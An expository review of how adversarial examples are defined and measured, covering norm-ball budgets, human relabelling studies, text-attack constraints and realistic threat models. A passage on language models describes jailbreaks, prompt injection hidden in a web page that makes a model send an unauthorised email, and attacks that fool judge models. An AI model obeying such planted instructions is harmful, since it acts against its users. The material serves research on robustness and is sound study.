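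Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much of the space of possible images each class occupies. They fitted a box around the images in each class and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes filled almost none of the space. With values like these, a related theorem about images spread smoothly over the whole space gives a probability of attack below zero. This result is uninformative, so the theorem cannot explain why, as described earlier, attacks become easier at higher resolutions.

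### Constant or exact in the ball

Gourdeau and colleagues asked whether a learner can find a robust model from labelled examples in the first place. They compared two measures of risk, each of them the probability that a random input x has a bad point z in the ball around it:

- Constant in the ball: f(z) ≠ c(x) for some z.
- Exact in the ball: f(z) ≠ c(z) for some z.

The constant and exact measures are the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions under other names. A model scores perfectly on the constant measure if it gives x's correct label throughout the ball, and on the exact measure if it gives every point in the ball that point's own correct label, even where it differs from x's. If the budget grows until the ball covers every possible input, a perfect constant score requires the model to give every input the same label, while a perfect exact score requires it to label every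 input correctly.

The constant measure gives especially strange results for parity rules, which label an input by whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping one of those bits always changes the correct label, so even a classifier that is always correct has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore chose the exact measure.

Their main result is that, under the exact measure, no non-trivial class of rules is efficiently robustly learnable when the data may follow any distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. A class is trivial if it contains at most two rules and those rules disagree on every input. "Efficiently" limits only the number of training examples, which may grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input and the required accuracy and confidence. The result therefore holds even for a learner with unlimited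 computing power.

For example, suppose the correct rule is either "answer x₁" or "answer x₂", and the bits x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. A learner that picks either rule makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, but it cannot tell from any number of examples which rule is correct. An attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the rules give different answers, so any answer the model gives is wrong under one of them. The model's exact-in-the-ball risk is therefore at least 50% under one of the two rules.

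This distribution is contrived, but Gourdeau and colleagues found a similar problem with uniformly random strings. Monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable if the attacker's budget grows no faster than log n, but not if it grows faster. A long conjunction is almost never true of a random string, so the learner sees almost only negative examples and cannot tell which features matter. An attacker with enough flips can reach strings on which two such conjunctions disagree. Unlike the √n bound, which concerns how far an attacker can magnify an existing error, the log n threshold concerns whether a learner can obtain a robust model from a reasonable number of examples.

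### Inputs without labels

The error-region definition best describes what an attack achieves. It is the only one of the three under which success always means that the model is wrong about the input it is given, so a perfect model has no adversarial examples. It also fits the broad definition from 2017, which requires only a mistake.

However, applying the error-region definition requires the correct label of every changed input, and a dataset has labels only for the originals. Wang and colleagues therefore call this definition typically unmeasurable and use the corrupted-instance definition instead, which needs only the original's label. Goodfellow described this shortcut in his lecture.

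Missing labels also make learning harder. Gourdeau contrasts the 2019 impossibility result with work by Montasser and colleagues from the same year, which gives guarantees for any distribution under the constant measure. Their learner can add all permitted variations of each training example to the training data with the example's label, but under the exact measure that label might be wrong.

Gourdeau therefore considers learners that can ask for more information. Asking for the labels of individual inputs near the training examples does not solve the problem, because for monotone conjunctions the number of questions still grows exponentially with the attacker's budget. A more powerful learner can ask whether its model agrees with the truth throughout a ball, and receives a counterexample if it doesn't. This makes robust learning possible for many classes, provided the ball is as large as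 the attacker's budget.

Probably no one could answer that question for photographs, since even a small ball contains far more images than anyone could inspect. Individual inputs can also be hard to label. Gourdeau cites a 1992 study by Baum and Lang in which a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters for people to label, and many looked meaningless to them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* allows for this by giving the ground truth an extra label for nonsensical inputs.

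Diochnos and colleagues suggest separating the definition of success from the method of estimating it. For them, an attack succeeds if the perturbed input falls in the error region, where the model's prediction differs from the true label. When the perturbed input's true label is unknown, the original input's label is used instead. This seems the right compromise, but the estimate is only as good as the assumption of truth proximity, which holds that small perturbations don't change the true label.

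Whether that assumption holds depends on the data. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends the constant measure when a wide margin separates the classes and the exact measure when many inputs lie near the boundary. Gourdeau gives the boats and dogs of CIFAR-10 as an example of well-separated classes, whereas in MNIST a small change can turn a 3 into an 8. For images, researchers can shrink the budget until the copied label is safe, and check this by asking people to relabel attacked images. They can't do the same for the spam filter, because flipping one feature is already the smallest possible change and can turn spam into an innocent message.

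## Whether a small distance preserves meaning

The usual norms do not reliably place inputs of the same class close together and inputs of different classes far apart. Some changes that hardly matter to people are large in every norm. Some small changes turn one thing into another, so the original image's label can be wrong for the perturbed one.

### A shift of one pixel

If a row of six pixels alternates between white and black, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), sliding the pattern one pixel to the right gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and changes every pixel by its full range. The ℓ0 norm of the change is 6, the ℓ2 norm is √6 (about 2.45), and the ℓ∞ norm is 1, which are the largest values possible for a six-pixel image. In photographs, a shift hardly alters smooth areas, but pixels along a sharp edge change by far more than the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

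People usually don't notice when a photograph is shifted by one pixel. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 people pairs of photographs side by side and asked whether the two were the same. Participants knew that some pairs might be shifted, but they still answered "same" 80.7% of the time for pairs one pixel apart, compared with 93.3% for identical pairs. Classifiers can be more sensitive. Ghildyal and Liu cite an experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which a one-pixel shift changed a classifier's top answer for 30% of 1,000 images.

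The Wasserstein distance can handle shifts better. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) measures a change to an image by how much brightness moves between pixels and how far. Moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1. Attacks within that limit reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%, and adversarial training against them raised accuracy under attack to 76%. But the Wasserstein distance can also rate a slight change as large. In a six-pixel example from the same paper, making the whole image slightly greyer is a small change in the ℓ∞ norm but a large one in the Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to move halfway across the image.

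The norms also do not match what people notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) measured how large several kinds of change to an image had to be before participants could detect them. If people judged changes by their ℓ∞ norm, these thresholds would all have the same ℓ∞ size. For an image of a cat, the median threshold was 12 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for one kind of change and 35 for another. The ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms failed similar tests.

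A person can notice that an image has been perturbed and still see the same object in it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people picked out perturbed images more than 80% of the time at the standard budget of 8/255, so these perturbations are often visible. That matters to an attacker who has to avoid suspicion, but the label copied from the original image is still correct as long as the perturbed image shows the same object.

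### When the label changes and the model's answer does not

The copied label is wrong if a small perturbation changes what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study models that fail to respond to such changes. Let x be an input that the model f classifies correctly, and c the ground truth. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x′ for which

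f(x′) = f(x), c(x′) ≠ c(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

provided that x′ still belongs to some real class and isn't just nonsense. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and an overly invariant model still answers "3". This counts as a successful attack under the error-region definition but not under the other two, which would give the model credit for holding firm.

The budget keeps the definition from becoming trivial. Without it, an attacker who started from a 3 could submit any ordinary 8 that the model already mistakes for a 3.

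Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to misalignment between the distance and the ground truth. A distance d is aligned if, for every input x, every x₁ in the same class and every x₂ in a different class,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

A small ℓ2 distance between two photographs does not guarantee that they have the same meaning. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple was a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm, added to the original photograph, was imperceptible.

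When a distance measure doesn't match how people judge meaning, no single budget works. Suppose an image of the digit 3 is at distance 4 from an image that people read as a 5, and at distance 9 from a slightly shifted copy of itself. A model can pass a test with a distance budget of 3 and still mislabel the shifted copy. With a budget of 9, it can pass only by labelling the 5 as a 3.

### Why a perfect distance is out of reach

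Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance, which would let the rest of the definition stand, is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

Suppose we have an aligned distance for handwritten digits. We can store ten labelled images, one of each digit, and give every new image the label of the nearest stored image. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is the nearest, because it is the only one of the ten in the same class. The label is therefore always right, so ten examples are enough to build a perfect classifier. The argument also works in reverse. Given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two inputs as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. That distance is aligned, but we need a perfect classifier to compute it.

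Alignment requires every picture of a cat to be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog. Copying an image's label to its neighbors within ε requires much less, only that no image of another class lies within that distance. A small enough budget can meet this condition even if the distance is imperfect. The lemma therefore allows norm-bounded tests with small budgets, but it rules out a general formula for distance that would let a norm-style definition cover all the changes that keep a label and none that alter it.

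### Relabelling handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the budgets in use were small enough to preserve meaning. They used MNIST, the only image dataset for which researchers had then trained models to withstand large perturbations. They took 100 random test digits and searched the training set for similar-looking digits of other classes, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. For the ℓ∞ norm, they then changed each test digit's pixel values towards those of its match as far as the budget allowed. For the ℓ0 norm, they copied only the groups of pixels from the match that seemed necessary to change the digit.

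One member of the team also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the perturbation budget. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Attack | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% |
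| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The last row undermines any claim of robustness at ε = 0.4. For most test digits, the ball contains an image that people read as a different digit, so a model that gives one answer throughout the ball must be wrong somewhere in it.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proved that one network would keep the correct original label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 for at least 87% of test digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where a change within the ball makes a different label correct. On the automated examples, including those that had not changed people's minds, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human labellers on only 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results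 section. On the hand-made examples, agreement was 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

Other defences showed the same pattern. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 92% at ε = 0.3 by the usual measure, but it agreed with people on none of the automated examples at that budget that had changed the human label. An undefended network agreed on 33% of them. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that larger budgets led to less agreement with people. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

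Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a network can learn to ignore changes that matter and still score well on ordinary digits. In their model, the sign of one feature, x₁ = ±0.5, determines the correct label. A second feature, x₂ = ±1, has the same sign as x₁ in almost all of the dataset but not in the wider world. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99 can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the correct label, but can't change the sign of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has nearly perfect robust accuracy but is wrong whenever the attacker changes x₁ in this way.

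In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and survives large perturbations, although it has little to do with being an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks rely less on features like this, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

### Photographs at the standard budget

The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are unusually large, roughly ten times the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, and MNIST digits are simple shapes that a few strokes can alter. Tramèr and colleagues still expect the same conflict on other datasets once models there become robust enough. They point to defences that already aimed for robustness to perturbations of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, although earlier work had shown that perturbations of 25/255 could reliably fool human labellers.

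Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether the standard budget preserves meaning. They trained a network with a then-record robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and collected the 2,629 attacked test images that it misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

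By this rule, 727 of the images, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most human labellers made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. Most of the rest were too ambiguous to label.

| Test images | Network | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 left after removing invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

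The human figures depend on the assumption that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. Three labellers from the team that built the network are also a weak basis for a precise estimate. CIFAR-10 images are small enough for people to misread even without an attack. But the labellers' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the attacks caused much of the difficulty.

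These results partly support the reply. At 8/255, most of the network's errors are real errors, and it remains 17 points behind people after the invalid images are removed. But a perfect score on the benchmark is neither possible nor desirable if some of its labels are wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues also project that, with more data and computing power, accuracy would level off at around 90%, close to their estimate for people.

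The share of adversarial images whose meaning has changed probably depends on the network under attack. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations, mostly limited in the ℓ2 norm, could change which object people saw in a photograph when they were generated from a robust network, but not from an ordinary one. A perturbation budget that preserved meaning in tests of weak models may therefore stop doing so as models become more robust.

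Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes an attack within 8/255 that made a strong model label a house "road" and a view of the sea "mountain". A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model's labels for the altered images. Two images shown to one audience are weak evidence, but the usual scoring would count both as model failures.

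Models can also be too invariant in ways that a perturbation budget does not capture. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), recognisable images are turned into coloured noise, yet the attacked model keeps its original label with nearly full confidence. These are not invariance-based examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because the perturbations are as large as the image content and the result belongs to no class. They are still inputs designed to make a model err, and a test limited to small perturbations would miss them.

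### One word in a sentence

Even the smallest edit to a text can change its correct label, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Words are also discrete, like the bytes of a program, so a change to one can't be shrunk until a reader would overlook it.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore define a successful attack as a change that fools the model and meets a set of linguistic constraints. They illustrate four kinds with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

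- Meaning: "winter's day" would violate this constraint.
- Grammar: so would "Shall I compares thee".
- Overlap, a limit on how many characters change: replacing "summer's" with "5umm3r's" and garbling other words uses up the allowance, even if a reader can still work out the line.
- Non-suspicion: "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line.

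The constraints that apply depend on the attacker. A plagiarised essay meant to get past a checker needs good grammar, while readers of a pirated document may not care that it looks altered. A change that preserves the meaning can also change the correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Both attacks represent words as vectors and accept a replacement if its vector is similar enough to the original word's. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic" with "sappy", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the altered review.

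Human judges rated whether the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The team then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejected any change in which a grammar checker found a new error. Human ratings guided both thresholds. The target was BERT, a language model the team had adapted to each task.

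| Task | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Nearly all of the drop came from the rules about meaning. Removing the word-similarity threshold raised success rates again, to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised them by about two points at most.

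BERT may still have been vulnerable to other rewordings despite the low success rates, because a strict threshold rejects many good paraphrases along with the bad ones, and the attack could only swap individual words. Similarity between vectors is also a distance, with the same risk of misalignment as a norm. But the experiment does show that a success rate for text means little unless the constraints are known. TextFooler had appeared to beat GeneticAttack, for example, but its advantage came from looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both search methods, GeneticAttack's found more successful examples.

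### When there is no original to preserve

For a sentiment classifier, each review has a correct answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that success is much harder to define for general-purpose language models, which write free text and have no single task.

Limiting attacks to a norm ball around the original made sense for images because the altered image had to keep its true class. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards, has no original to stay close to, since the model should not produce that content in response to any prompt. Attackers can therefore write whatever they like, and researchers have no natural perturbation budget for comparing attacks.

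Researchers have no agreed ground truth for "harmful" either. They usually ask another language model to judge the output, but many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack aimed at the judge can also fool it. People without the relevant expertise are not always better judges, since they may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Some prompts, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, produce harmful text without revealing any weakness in the model.

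It can be easy to tell whether an attack succeeded even when the set of possible attacks is unlimited. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to make it take an unauthorised action, such as sending an email. It is easy to check whether the model sent the email.

Rando and colleagues consider the view that jailbreaks are the simpler problem, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs rather than label every input correctly. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes "never produce this output" hard to define and test. Another view is that the field was right to move from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could set a budget for jailbreaks, such as a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to.

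Rando and colleagues still see value in narrow problems. They describe robustness in a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. It is necessary only if the budget is small enough to keep other classes out of the ball, and 0.4 on MNIST is too large. They advise each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real security weakness or to advance scientific understanding. An attack on a loosely defined target can expose a real weakness if the harm is clear, but advancing understanding requires a problem precise enough to measure progress.

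## Whether real attackers make small changes

By mid-2018, dozens of papers had proposed defences against small perturbations, and many gave security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow, Andersen and Dahl argued that these defences matched no real security problem. They adopted the broad definition from 2017 and accepted that people attack machine-learning systems, but they doubted that attackers start with an input they did not choose and change it only slightly.

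Their argument has five steps:

1. Research that claims to improve security should describe a plausible attacker and point to at least one real system that such an attacker might target.
2. The nearest realistic counterpart to an attacker confined to a norm ball is one whose changes must go completely unnoticed.
3. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers face that limit, and found none. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but one who fails with a subtle change can try a larger one.
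4. Even for an attacker who did face that limit, a norm would measure visibility badly, as the example of a one-pixel shift shows.
5. Many of the defences increase errors on ordinary inputs, which helps an attacker who changes nothing at all.

They concluded that researchers should either study more realistic attackers or give another reason for studying small perturbations. They exempted an older spam study that limited the number of changed features, because it gave a realistic reason for the limit. The third step is the easiest to dispute, since one convincing counterexample would refute it.

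### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by their action space, the set of inputs or changes open to them.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | A photograph with invisible noise (no real attacker found who needs this) |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
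| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding advert that makes a voice assistant place an order |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the required content or does the required job | A spam email that still advertises the product |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises faces |

The people who see the altered input can be on the attacker's side. Viewers of the pirated boxing match know that the stream is illegal and will put up with cropping or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Malware belongs with spam in the fourth row, although human perception may not matter for malware at all.

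Some of the examples need extra assumptions. For instance, the voice assistant attack has to sound innocent only if someone is listening and the assistant does not confirm the order aloud. Otherwise the attacker can play any noise that works, and the case belongs in the last row.

### Who chooses the starting point

The attacker must start from a given input in the first two action spaces, but can choose a convenient one or create one from scratch in the other three. For example, a spammer who must deliver one particular message is in a much weaker position than one who can deliver any advertisement for the product.

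Suppose a spammer has 1,000 drafts of an advertisement, and the filter blocks 999 of them even after small changes. The filter's robust accuracy on these drafts is 99.9%, because that measure averages over starting points, but the spammer can send the remaining draft to everyone.

Attackers often have no original from which to measure a change. Spammers who put their text into pictures compose the whole picture to avoid detection. If a gang has been banned from a building and cameras at the door look for its members' faces, any member can try to enter in any disguise that the guards will not notice, and how much the disguise changes their face does not affect whether they get in.

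It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them. Most research on small perturbations assumes that the defender goes first and must withstand every later attack, whereas spammers and filter designers take turns. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley and others designed to handle deliberate misspellings. A determined attacker could still beat that filter, but it dealt with a method spammers were using at the time.

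### The knocked-over stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often use the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Researchers have done this with stickers, although the stickers were easy to see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

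Removing a stop sign also works against a perfect classifier, because no sign is left to classify. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since wind blows signs over and some junctions lack signs they should have. A car that can cope with a missing stop sign is also better protected against an altered one.

Gilmer and colleagues also found more practical alternatives in other popular scenarios. Someone could alter a licence plate to fool a traffic camera, but a person may review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable would defeat both the camera and the reviewer. A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would notice. Ordinary forgery might go undetected for longer. At a guarded checkpoint, a good prosthetic disguise would be more useful than patterned glasses that fool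 only the face-recognition system.

These are judgements about what a sensible attacker would do, and Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches. They had no records of what attackers had actually tried against most of these systems.

### The test-set attack

The fifth step of the argument relies on what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed inputs until the model gets one wrong. Any model with a test error above zero is vulnerable, and a defence that raises the test error makes the attack easier.

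Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of clean images, compared with 4.8% for a normally trained one. By this measure the defence made the network easier to attack, since an attacker submitting random test images would need about 8 tries on average to find an error, rather than about 21.

People with no special training can run this kind of attack. "Not Hotdog" was a popular phone app that reported whether a photograph showed a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues found Twitter users fooling it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The stakes were low, but the users had no access to the model and didn't care whether the trick was visible.

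A very low test error does not solve the problem either. On one synthetic dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. But that attacker searched for errors instead of waiting for them to occur, and nobody had shown that the mathematics behind the result applied to photographs.

### A robust model outside its ball

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which many researchers had failed to break within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They replaced this budget with a requirement that the attacker's image clearly show the original digit.

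The first attack changed only the background of each image. The foreground was defined as every pixel within two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

The second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using gradients or any knowledge of the network or its training data. If one line failed, the attacker tried another. Finding an error took a median of 6 queries.

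The result shows how little the defence offers against an attacker with a different action space. It does not refute the defence, because Mądry and colleagues had never claimed robustness to such changes. A larger budget would not help, because the altered images were so far from the originals that a ball of that size would include images of other digits. Training on lines and background marks might well stop these two attacks, but it would not show robustness to changes the defender did not foresee. To measure that, Gilmer and colleagues suggest training on some families of content-preserving changes and testing on others.

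### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow co-authored the paper but disagreed with its use of test error, and he explained his view in a signed subsection. His co-authors had written that a classifier with mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should, intuitively, be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. He argued that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them and whether other models share them.

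His example is the fast gradient sign method. For a given budget, it turns each image into a single new image. These new images occupy zero volume in the input space, so a random search would practically never find one. Yet most undefended models fail on them with very high probability, and an attacker can compute each one in a single step.

In a lecture the same summer, Goodfellow described how he would choose between two models with equal error volumes. He would prefer the one that was less confident in its mistakes, or whose mistakes were harder to find, less useful to the attacker or less likely to transfer from similar models. He would also prefer a model that behaves randomly enough not to repeat the same mistake on the same input.

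Goodfellow also objected that an ordinary test set assumes no attacker is ever present, while a robustness test assumes one always is. A designer should estimate how often attacks will happen. Suppose that a share p of inputs comes from an attacker who keeps within the budget, and that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets all of these wrong. Using Mądry and colleagues' results, the two networks are equally accurate overall when

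95.2(1 − p) = 87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p,

which gives p ≈ 0.15. The robust network is the better choice only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks of this kind. For one defence on ImageNet, Goodfellow put the break-even point at 7.1%. A stronger attack on the defended model would raise the break-even point. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally costly, which a bank or a hospital would not.

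Goodfellow still considers the test-set attack a problem, but for a different reason. An attacker who has found one mistake can send the same input every time, so a model that is wrong on one input in a million may be wrong on every input from that attacker. In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" once someone finds a weak point, even if its outputs are partly random. He called for models that keep changing their decisions while in use, but admitted that he had no complete solution.

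### Small perturbations as basic research

In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow defended the study of small perturbations as basic research. He wrote that it can reveal something fundamental about deep networks and may later help with the kinds of security problem the paper describes. In the lecture, he called norm balls the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient.

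His co-authors largely agreed with this. They wrote that errors found by an optimiser are still errors and worth removing, and proposed presenting such defences as contributions to machine learning. The disagreement is therefore mostly about papers that claim to make a system safer.

Carlini and colleagues argue that failure inside the ball predicts failure against realistic attackers. But success inside the ball is poor evidence that a system is secure, since the MNIST network passed there and still failed completely outside it.

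### A contest without a budget

Two months after the paper on rules, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow also co-wrote, proposed a contest without the norm-ball constraint. Each model would classify a picture as "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would have the model's code and weights, and could submit any picture, including one drawn from scratch.

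An attack would succeed if the model answered "bird" when every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed a bicycle, or the reverse. Abstaining would not count as a mistake. To stop a model from always abstaining, the rules required it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures.

The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Every few weeks the organisers would put new defences up for attack, with smaller prizes for breaking them. A warm-up before the main contest tested defences against three fixed attacks, two that altered pixels and one that moved or rotated the picture. Brown and colleagues expected people to build defences that worked only against those three attacks, which was part of their case for an open contest.

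Human judges supplied the missing labels, but because they had to inspect the pictures, each team could submit only ten a day. Ninety days without a successful attack would also fall well short of proving that a model is robust.

The contest is unrestricted in that it sets no norm limit and no starting point. The attacker is still content-constrained, in Gilmer and colleagues' terms, because the picture must show a bird or a bicycle. The contest also does not model a particular criminal, so it meets the objection to the norm ball better than it meets the demand for a real system.

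### What attackers do

Neither the rules paper nor the contest provided much evidence about real attackers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems or to models outside vision. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence, starting with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

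They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 uncertain cases among pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others they reviewed just looked different from the detector's training data.

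| Technique | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Restyled company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Some pages used more than one technique. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images. None of the tricks requires computing a gradient, and most are visible to anyone who looks closely.

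However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would not have included a page that the detector misclassified with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they can't tell for certain how an attacker produced a page. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they respond to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is much more cautious than the paper's title. They also say in the slides that a real attacker will choose the cheapest method that works.

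The sophisticated methods are harder to use against large services. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's spam defences. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of neural network that most papers attack. An attacker who sends thousands of queries to estimate a gradient may never get past the first layer, and blocked attackers usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

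Query counts also leave out much of the effort behind an attack. In a 2021 competition, entrants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages without changing how they looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winning team of two used 320 queries, but took 42 days and relied on deep knowledge of web pages. The third-placed entrant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, most of them probably automated.

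Research had paid little attention to these costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 27% did not mention economics at all. 63% were about images and only 5% about malware, phishing or network intrusion. Apruzzese and colleagues still support research on attackers with perfect knowledge, because nobody can rule out that such attackers will appear, but they ask researchers to include the costs in the threat model.

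### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% described systems that gave outsiders both access to the model and a way to submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The figure was 34.6% for systems that let outsiders submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

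They also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published black-box attacks need:

| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Systems that allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | About 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | About 16% |

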